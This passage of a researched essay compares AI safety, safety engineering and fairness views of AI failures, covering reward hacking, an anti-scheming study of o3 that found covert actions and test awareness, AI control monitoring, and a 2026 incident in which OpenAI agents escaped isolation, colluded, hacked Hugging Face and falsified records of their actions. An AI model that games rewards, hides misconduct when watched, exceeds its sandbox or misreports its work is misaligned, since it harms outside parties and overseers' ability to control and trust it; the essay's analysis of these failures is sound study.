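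**Reward hacking.** A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by closing its eyes. If its designners notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward bleach use, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggest tripwires, deliberate loopholes that raise an alarm when exploited, but add that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the tripwire and do something less obvious.

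**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Its owner could judge its work properly by inspecting the office for hours, but cannot do this after every training run, so designers use quicker signals, such as whether the owner looks pleased. One proposal is to give the robot the owner's careful judgement in a small share of cases and have it learn to predict that judgement in the rest.

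**Safe exploration** concerns systems that learn by trying things. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

**Distributional shift** is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. A cleaning robot trained in a factory, for example, may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office. Confident errors are the worst because people are less likely to check them. One remedy is to reweight the training data. If 10% of a car's training images show night-time but half its driving will be at night, each night image is given nine times the weight of a day image. This works only if the correct answer for a given image is the same in both settings, which the designers can't test without new labelled data. Reweighting also becomes unreliable when the two settings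 differ a lot, and it can't help if the training data contains no night images.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned several of these problems into small computer games. In one, an agent waters tomatoes but can also step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because neither program had a way to detect the difference.

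Roytburg and Miller trace the five problems to the philosophers. They link side effects to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, and scalable oversight to the question of how anyone could supervise a superintelligence. The problems are worth solving even if superintelligence never arrives, which helped the agenda spread.

Amodei and colleagues also listed fairness as a related problem, alongside privacy, security and transparency. They called such research urgent and expected it to overlap with theirs. Arguably it already did, since the hospital software that used cost as a measure of need had a wrong objective in their sense, and Black patients lost care because of it.

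Amodei and colleagues picked out engineering researchers who study the safety of cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that act on the physical world. They admired these researchers' mathematical verification of the collision-avoidance system for American aircraft. But the researchers had done little with modern machine learning, where such verification is often infeasible. Amodei and colleagues credited engineers with proofs about software but left out their work on organisations, an omission that Raji and Dobbe later criticised.

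### How the agenda has changed

The cleaning robot learns by trial and error in a physical space. The most capable AI systems of the following decade were language models, which learn first by predicting text, and the research changed accordingly.

*Learning from human feedback* began as an answer to the oversight problem. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 of these comparisons, the figure could do a backflip. A simulated robot hand that learned in the same way put itself between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

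Developers now use the method on chatbots. Raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This training made chatbots far more useful and less offensive, but a chatbot can also score well by flattering people or sounding confident, much as the robot hand did by blocking the view.

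Researchers in *interpretability* study the model's internal workings instead. In 2022 researchers located some of the parameters that a language model used to recall facts, and edited those parameters so that the model answered questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. If they could find a model's goals as easily, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour, but nobody can reliably find goals this way yet.

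Other researchers test for *dangerous capabilities*, such as whether a model can find security flaws or help someone make a weapon. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested, among other things, whether a model could talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity. Researchers in *AI control* assume that a model may be working against them and look for ways to use it anyway. For example, a weaker model they trust might read all the code a stronger one writes and send the most suspicious parts to a person.

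Since about 2023, many researchers have studied whether models deceive people or behave differently in tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. They taught OpenAI's o3 model written principles against covert action and trained it to reason about them before acting. The model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations, which covered more than 180 situations unlike those in training.

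The model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, covert actions became rarer, and when they weakened it, covert actions became more common. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. The situations were artificial, and a covert action doesn't prove a hidden long-term goal. But the result is direct evidence that people can't easily verify what a trained system will do.

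### Is it intelligence or power that matters?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they object that the argument for priority conflates intelligence with power. People today can change the planet's climate because they have technology that their distant ancestors, whose brains were much the same, lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the important question is how much power AI gets to alter the world, and that people can limit that power however capable the system is.

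On this view, much AI safety work is meant to make an all-powerful system harmless, when it would be easier to keep the system from becoming all-powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow tools from safety engineering and computer security that don't depend on perfect alignment. Engineers can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and fit circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

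Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerously literal-minded system would ever be given control of anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

The *AI 2027* group's reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, grants that intelligence is hard to compare in close cases but argues that extreme differences are clear. Mozart was plainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either while ignoring this. The reply also argues that the least careful organisations set the pace of adoption. In July 2025, an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owner took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. This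 counts against the expectation that developers will quickly redesign systems that misbehave.

The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the *AI 2027* group accepts that other forms of control can manage weaker systems, but expects these to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will have AI tools too, and that AI will never be much more capable than people who use it. As part of this argument, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Google DeepMind's £20 test is weak evidence for or against this prediction because, as they point out, people often give to charity voluntarily.

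An incident in 2026 gave some support to both sides. OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and hacked the servers of several organisations, including the model-sharing website Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown security flaws to look for information about a benchmark called ExploitGym. Isolation failed at a company with strong reasons to get it right, but improving it is an ordinary engineering task.

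Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone doesn't confer power. Their confidence in gradual testing is less convincing, because it assumes that a system will behave the same way when the stakes rise, and the o3 experiment gives a reason to doubt that. They and the *AI 2027* group now agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from autonomously controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Oddly, the *AI 2027* group can imagine handing important decisions to AI one day, once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

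## Where the fault lies when an AI system fails

When an AI system does harm, someone has to decide what to fix and who should be held responsible. AI safety researchers tend to look for the fault in the goals the model has learned. Safety engineers look for a missing constraint somewhere in the whole system, as in Leveson's STAMP model. Fairness researchers usually start with the institution that chose to use the system and the people harmed by it.

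| | AI safety | Safety engineering | AI fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The trained model and its goals | The model together with its operators, managers and regulators | The institution using the system and the people it makes decisions about |
| Typical harm | A capable model acts against its developers' intentions | Death or injury when a system leaves its safe limits | Wrongful refusals, accusations or arrests, mostly of people with little power |
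| Typical remedy | Better training, tests for hidden goals, limits on what the model can do | Constraints, feedback and independent barriers | Measuring who is harmed, giving them an appeal, or abandoning the system |
| Who is answerable | The developer | Everyone who controls part of the system, up to senior managers | The institution that deployed it |

Many researchers depart from these habits. AI control researchers put barriers around a model, much as an engineer would, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that safety and ethics papers share a concern about inadequate governance. But an investigator who stops after finding a familiar kind of fault may leave other faults uncorrected.

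### Raji and Dobbe's real-world cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed and looked for real failures that matched them.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of safe exploration with the Uber crash and a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a property AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but he relied too heavily on the automation and didn't step in. The NTSB found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention, which monitored their use of the steering wheel, was ineffective. Raji and Dobbe argue that everyone should have expected software on trial to make mistakes, so what mattered was whether the safety measures around it worked. However, they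 overstate their evidence on Uber by calling the company's safety culture the official cause of the crash, when the NTSB treated it only as a contributing factor.

One example of a side effect is Netflix's exposure of private viewing records through a public competition to improve its recommendations, which led to a lawsuit. "Concrete Problems" mostly assumes that designers would avoid a side effect if they knew how. But Netflix stood to gain from the disclosure, and its customers had a legal remedy only because American law protects video records unusually strongly. Specifying the objective more carefully does not help when the designer is willing to accept the harm.

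The third case, for scalable oversight, is a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records from the developers, so the system drew on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson couldn't adapt when a new drug changed lung-cancer treatment in 2018 on evidence from very few patients. But the hospital had already stopped working with IBM by 2017, so that can't be why it gave up on the system.

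These cases show that a description of the model's error may leave out most of what investigators would want to change. Because the cases are few and were hand-picked, they can't show how often each kind of fault occurs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. It used a risk model to decide which applications to investigate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality.

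In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority called the tax authority's processing of data on second nationality unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority should have deleted this data in 2014, but still held it for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the regulator found that the tax authority did not need the data to check applications, fight organised fraud or score risk.

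People often confuse the model with two other systems. One was a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which covered more than benefits. The ministry received a separate fine of €3.7 million for it (DutchNews, 2022). The other was SyRI, a fraud-detection scheme that combined data from several agencies. A court in The Hague ruled it unlawful in 2020.

The model picked out families, but officials then ruined them by treating small errors in paperwork as grounds for reclaiming a whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Besides the debts and lost homes, Dobbe records forced divorces and suicides.

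The failure can be seen as an alignment problem. The model learned to find applications that resembled those officials had previously judged incorrect. A parent who forgets a signature and a gang that invents children both submit incorrect applications, so the training examples were a poor guide to fraud. This view explains how officials' past judgements could become a risk score. But the officials who used the model meant to pursue errors harshly, so a model perfectly aligned with their wishes could have made matters worse.

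A safety engineer would treat this as a control problem and ask what should have stopped an unconfirmed suspicion from becoming a ruinous debt. The rules could have required officials to prove intent before reclaiming a whole allowance, or to stop collecting while a parent appealed. Parents' complaints gave the state information about the harm, but for years neither the tax authority nor the courts used it to correct the policy. This analysis explains why the harm went on for so long, but it is less useful for explaining why suspicion fell so heavily on families with foreign roots.

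Fairness researchers would see the case as an institutional injustice, because the tax authority chose to use nationality and chose to make families pay for its mistakes. This reading explains most of the case, provided it isn't reduced to a fairness metric. If the model had flagged families at the same rate whatever their nationality, the repayment rule would still have ruined families, though different ones. If the tax authority had kept the biased model but dropped the rule, a wrongful flag might have led only to an unpleasant inspection. The bias would still have been wrong, but far less destructive. The figure of more than 26,000 families is for wrongful accusations across the whole scandal, so it isn't a count of the model's errors.

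The remedies are mostly compatible, since the state could remove nationality from the model, soften the repayment rule and improve appeals all at once. But deleting data on nationality, which protects privacy, also makes it harder for an auditor to check whether other indicators, such as income or postcode, are having the same effect. A separate dataset that only auditors can use would reduce this conflict.

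According to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the regulator's review of 2023 found hardly any improvement since parliament's investigators had identified algorithms as a major factor in the scandal.

### Systems that do not work at all

Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use such cases to argue that people who debate the values of AI systems often fail to ask first whether the systems work.

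"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed, drawn from a public database of more than 800 controversies involving AI and algorithms. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were poorly engineered. Idaho, for example, discarded two-thirds of its records because of errors before building a formula to limit disability assistance, and the officials who heard appeals felt unqualified to question the results. Other systems failed only in conditions their designers hadn't planned for, or did much less than the seller had promised.

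A British case shows how much damage an unchecked tool can do. After the BBC exposed cheating in an English test for foreign students, the testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas before getting an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If that rate is the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations.

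Raji and colleagues criticise both fairness research and AI safety. Audits of hiring tools check selection rates against the four-fifths rule but rarely test whether the tool predicts anything useful. The retailer's screening model would probably pass if it picked applicants at random. Raji and colleagues also call fears that people will lose control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well.

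They selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their 283 examples can't be used to estimate what share of deployed systems fail. The examples do show that a system can cause serious harm without pursuing a goal of its own, a possibility that loss-of-control scenarios leave out. The researchers' approach also has a practical advantage in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

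### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 were much harder to describe as a case of technology not working. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden code. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to be isolated from the others. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

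Many of these agents were attempting tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper describing the test and believed the scoring program would check how they obtained each code. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

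The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, and linked it to the intrusion a day later.

### Why the agents did it, and why nobody stopped them

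The evidence for the AI safety reading is unusually direct because investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. Others refused to take part. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, the kind of all-purpose means that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis describes.

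OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead, and the training process rewarded the agent for doing so. OpenAI found that such cheating and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training agents to work in teams.

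A safety engineer would pay more attention to the missed warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using improvised messages and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood that agents were communicating. The company already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

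The design also had a weakness that a fault tree might have revealed. Two separate barriers were supposed to isolate the agents from other agents and from the internet, but both depended on the same internal service, which the agents used to get past them.

The institutional reading starts with OpenAI's choice to run the test with some safeguards switched off, while an outside company bore the risk without having agreed to it. Legal responsibility is uncertain. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking must be done knowingly to be an offence, and OpenAI may not have intended any attack. European rules may not cover the internal model either, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI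 attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. He had met OpenAI's executives within days, whereas the Dutch parents, who had far less influence over the institution that harmed them, waited years for anyone to listen.

Of the three, the engineering reading explains most about how a test turned into an attack on another company, because OpenAI had several chances to stop it without knowing anything about the agents' goals. But it can easily understate how unusual the hazard was. Unlike a faulty valve, these agents looked for gaps in their isolation and experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

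Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". One of OpenAI's own figures partly supports this complaint. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But a hundredfold reduction in the number of attackers would still have left about seven, and in July it took only one agent to find a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Hundreds of others were using it within hours.

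The evidence for the three readings is uneven. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, notes that their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the company's safeguards and internal inquiry worked. Most of what is known about the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour independently, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR can't rule out that the model sometimes misled them.

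### Where the remedies conflict

OpenAI has adopted remedies that suit all three readings. It is training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible, isolating its tests more thoroughly and setting clearer rules about who can halt a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Some of these measures can conflict. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to learn what its models could do at their most dangerous. Switching them back on would make the test less informative, but stronger isolation and monitoring would not. Monitoring can also conflict with training. If OpenAI rewarded agents for reasoning that its monitors don't flag, the agents might keep cheating and learn to write reasoning that hides it.

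Accountability can also discourage disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones. METR stands by its report's conclusions but admits that, while writing it, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it, whereas the NTSB can demand evidence after a crash whether or not the manufacturer likes its findings.

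### Working too well, or not working

The break-in is also the best evidence against Raji and colleagues, who called fears of losing control extremely premature. Four years later, agents found previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work and broke into a company that had nothing to do with their test. The agents worked too well for their safeguards to contain them. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

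The reply refutes the claim about timing, although people did regain control. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. The reply doesn't refute the larger argument of "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", and parts of the incident fit that paper's categories. The test contained impossible tasks and lacked safety features that OpenAI already used elsewhere. The agents could break into a well-defended company but still failed at the job they were given, misunderstanding how their test was scored.

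The reply does the most damage to the remedy. Consumer protection law can deal with a seller who makes false claims about a product, such as a fraud detector that accuses innocent people. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers and no advertising, so a regulator who only checked whether products worked as promised would have had no reason to examine it.

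## What counts as evidence of a risk

People often have to decide which risks to work on before anything has failed, and the three communities disagree about how much recorded harm they need to see first. Fairness researchers usually start from harm that has already happened. Safety engineers study past accidents, but they also look for hazards in aircraft that have never flown. AI safety researchers give priority to a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because of an argument about what highly capable systems would do.

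Waiting for harm can be dangerous even when people understand the risk well. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of pandemics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since 2009. The panels could draw on a long history of epidemics, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI.

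### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, each independent of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A chatbot with that record could still fail 3,000 times a day if it answered a million questions a day.

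In all three fields, a record with no failures can be compatible with a substantial risk. Even if none of the 50,000 or so earlier trips by Uber's self-driving cars along the Tempe route had hurt anybody, that record was compatible with a death every 17,000 trips. If a retailer's model for screening job applicants has scored only 30 qualified blind applicants and wrongly rejected none, it could still wrongly reject 10% of such applicants. An AI model that never sabotages its work in 1,000 tests might still do so once in every few hundred real tasks.

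Testing can't show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of a flight-control system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand systems running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini added that if you start with no strong beliefs about a system and it runs for a year without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of getting through the next year.

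These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted. Boeing made a similar mistake with its 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, but the 737's version differed in ways pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

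When engineers can't test how often a system will fail, they can try to calculate it from the failure rates of its parts. Leveson doubts that this works for novel systems, because a new design has no failure history. The maker of the Therac-25 put the chance that the machine's computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure. Kroll and colleagues add that failure rates for components often come from the manufacturer and assume proper maintenance, so multiplying them gives a false sense of control.

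Judgement can be more accurate than a calculation if it rests on knowledge of specific hazards. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### Incident reports, hazard analyses and tests

Recorded harm is the most concrete evidence, but the records are poor. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The database draws on news reports, so some of that rise may reflect greater interest from journalists. An entry may cover one faked video or a scandal that ruined thousands of families, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the amount of harm.

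The worst gaps in the evidence occur where victims don't know what happened. Patients whom hospital software passed over for extra care had no reason to contact a newspaper. Companies also keep near misses to themselves. OpenAI's staff saw agents gain forbidden access to the internet weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the public learned of that access only after the attack. Aviation has a better system. American pilots and controllers send more than 100,000 confidential reports a year to a NASA program, mostly about events that hurt nobody.

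Hazard analysis can find dangers that have never caused an accident. But it depends on what the analysts can imagine, and sometimes on what their employer wants to hear. Methods such as STPA also don't estimate how likely each hazard is. The Breakthrough Journal discusses a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to rule out ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but it couldn't rule out the secret production of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The journal's essayists ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. The objection is fair, and it shows how much such an analysis depends on its assumptions.

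AI safety researchers increasingly rely on tests in which a model deceives someone, breaks a rule or resists shutdown. The same essay argues that every high-profile incident of this kind involved a model in a setting designed to test its limits, and that people have drawn conclusions far beyond those settings. The essay claims no special expertise in AI, but it makes a good comparison with test pilots, who push a prototype until something fails without anyone concluding that airliners are about to crash. Still, a test pilot's crash is real, and so was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

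Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. An honest model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test and behaves. A pass raises the chance that the model is honest from 50% to only 52%, while a failure lowers it to 9%. Repeating the test may not help much, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

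Critics worry that no observation could count against the theory that AI is dangerous. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument for them to answer. They have an interest in the matter, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Reasoning from known facts is legitimate, and engineers do it whenever they analyse an unbuilt design. But someone who treats an AI's bad behaviour as a sign of danger has to accept good behaviour as at least slight evidence of safety.

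### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Researchers have also asked people how likely they think the risks are. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked different respondents differently worded questions about extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The following year it had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate for eight weeks.

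| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Other AI researchers in the same survey | The same outcome, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
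| Worried participants, after the debate | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants, after the debate | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The last two estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, although the participants had spent weeks reading each other's arguments. In the survey, researchers asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about extinction from AI by any route. Extinction through loss of control can't be the more likely of the two, because it is only one of those routes.

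Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such figures are guesses. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from data on millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. Superforecasters' good records don't make up for this, because they come from questions whose answers were known within a few years at most.

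They also call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They argue that a 10% estimate for nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that nobody can know yet, so more observation won't resolve the uncertainty.

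The AI Futures Project rejects giving speculative risks less priority. The asteroid example arguably supports this view, since a 2% chance of impact was enough to justify pointing telescopes at it, though not evacuating a country. How much evidence is enough depends on the action proposed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for restricting people because of anticipated harm than because of demonstrated harm.

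By that standard, the estimates can justify research and monitoring, because many informed people think the risk is far from negligible. They are too imprecise for fine calculations, such as whether a programme lowers the risk from 5% to 4.99%, because the experts' estimates differ by hundreds of times that amount.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

People often describe this dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that these labels run together four separate matters:

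- *capabilities*: whether the problem involves current AI or something much more advanced
- *impacts*: whether the effects come soon or far in the future
- *certainty*: how well anyone understands the problem
- *extremity*: how large the harm could be

Each is a matter of degree, and they don't always go together. The retailer's screening model is current technology, but if thousands of employers used models like it, the effects on women's careers could last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases because they fit neither label.

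The labels also lead people to attack arguments that nobody has made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts didn't expect superintelligence soon, and so didn't regard it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was imminent. They actually disagreed with Etzioni about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

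Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that a central cause of the divide may be the tension between studying the best-understood problems and studying the most extreme ones, which are seldom the same. Moral beliefs also matter. Someone who thinks the worst-off people should come first has a reason to study present-day injustice, whatever the chance of catastrophe.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the harms in incident databases could become an existential risk. In the usual picture, which she calls *decisive*, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the *accumulative* picture, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

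Her mechanism comes from systems analysis and has four stages. An initial disturbance, such as a faulty model or a wave of faked videos, affects one part of society. The effects spread to connected parts. They then reinforce one another, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, the system crosses a threshold beyond which a small shock produces a large, sudden change.

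Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made public debate almost impossible, and attackers can get into critical networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people who no longer trust any source of information can't co-ordinate a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

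She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is evidence that damage could spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered within a few years, and connections between countries also helped vaccines to spread.

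Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic, and that monitoring and computer simulations could identify thresholds. Until someone does so, her hypothesis, like the decisive one, gives observers no way to judge how close the danger is. It does change the value of ordinary evidence, however. A biased benefits system matters first because it harms families, but on her account it may also matter because it destroys trust that a country will need in a crisis.

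Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly match accumulative risk, though they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. They note that her account still depends heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about what companies do in the normal course of business. For example, chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds the decline of journalism without anyone intending it.

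### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's view best supports the claim that ordinary experience will keep providing evidence of risks in time to act. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into products and adopting those products, and argue that the later stages happen only as fast as people, companies and laws change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

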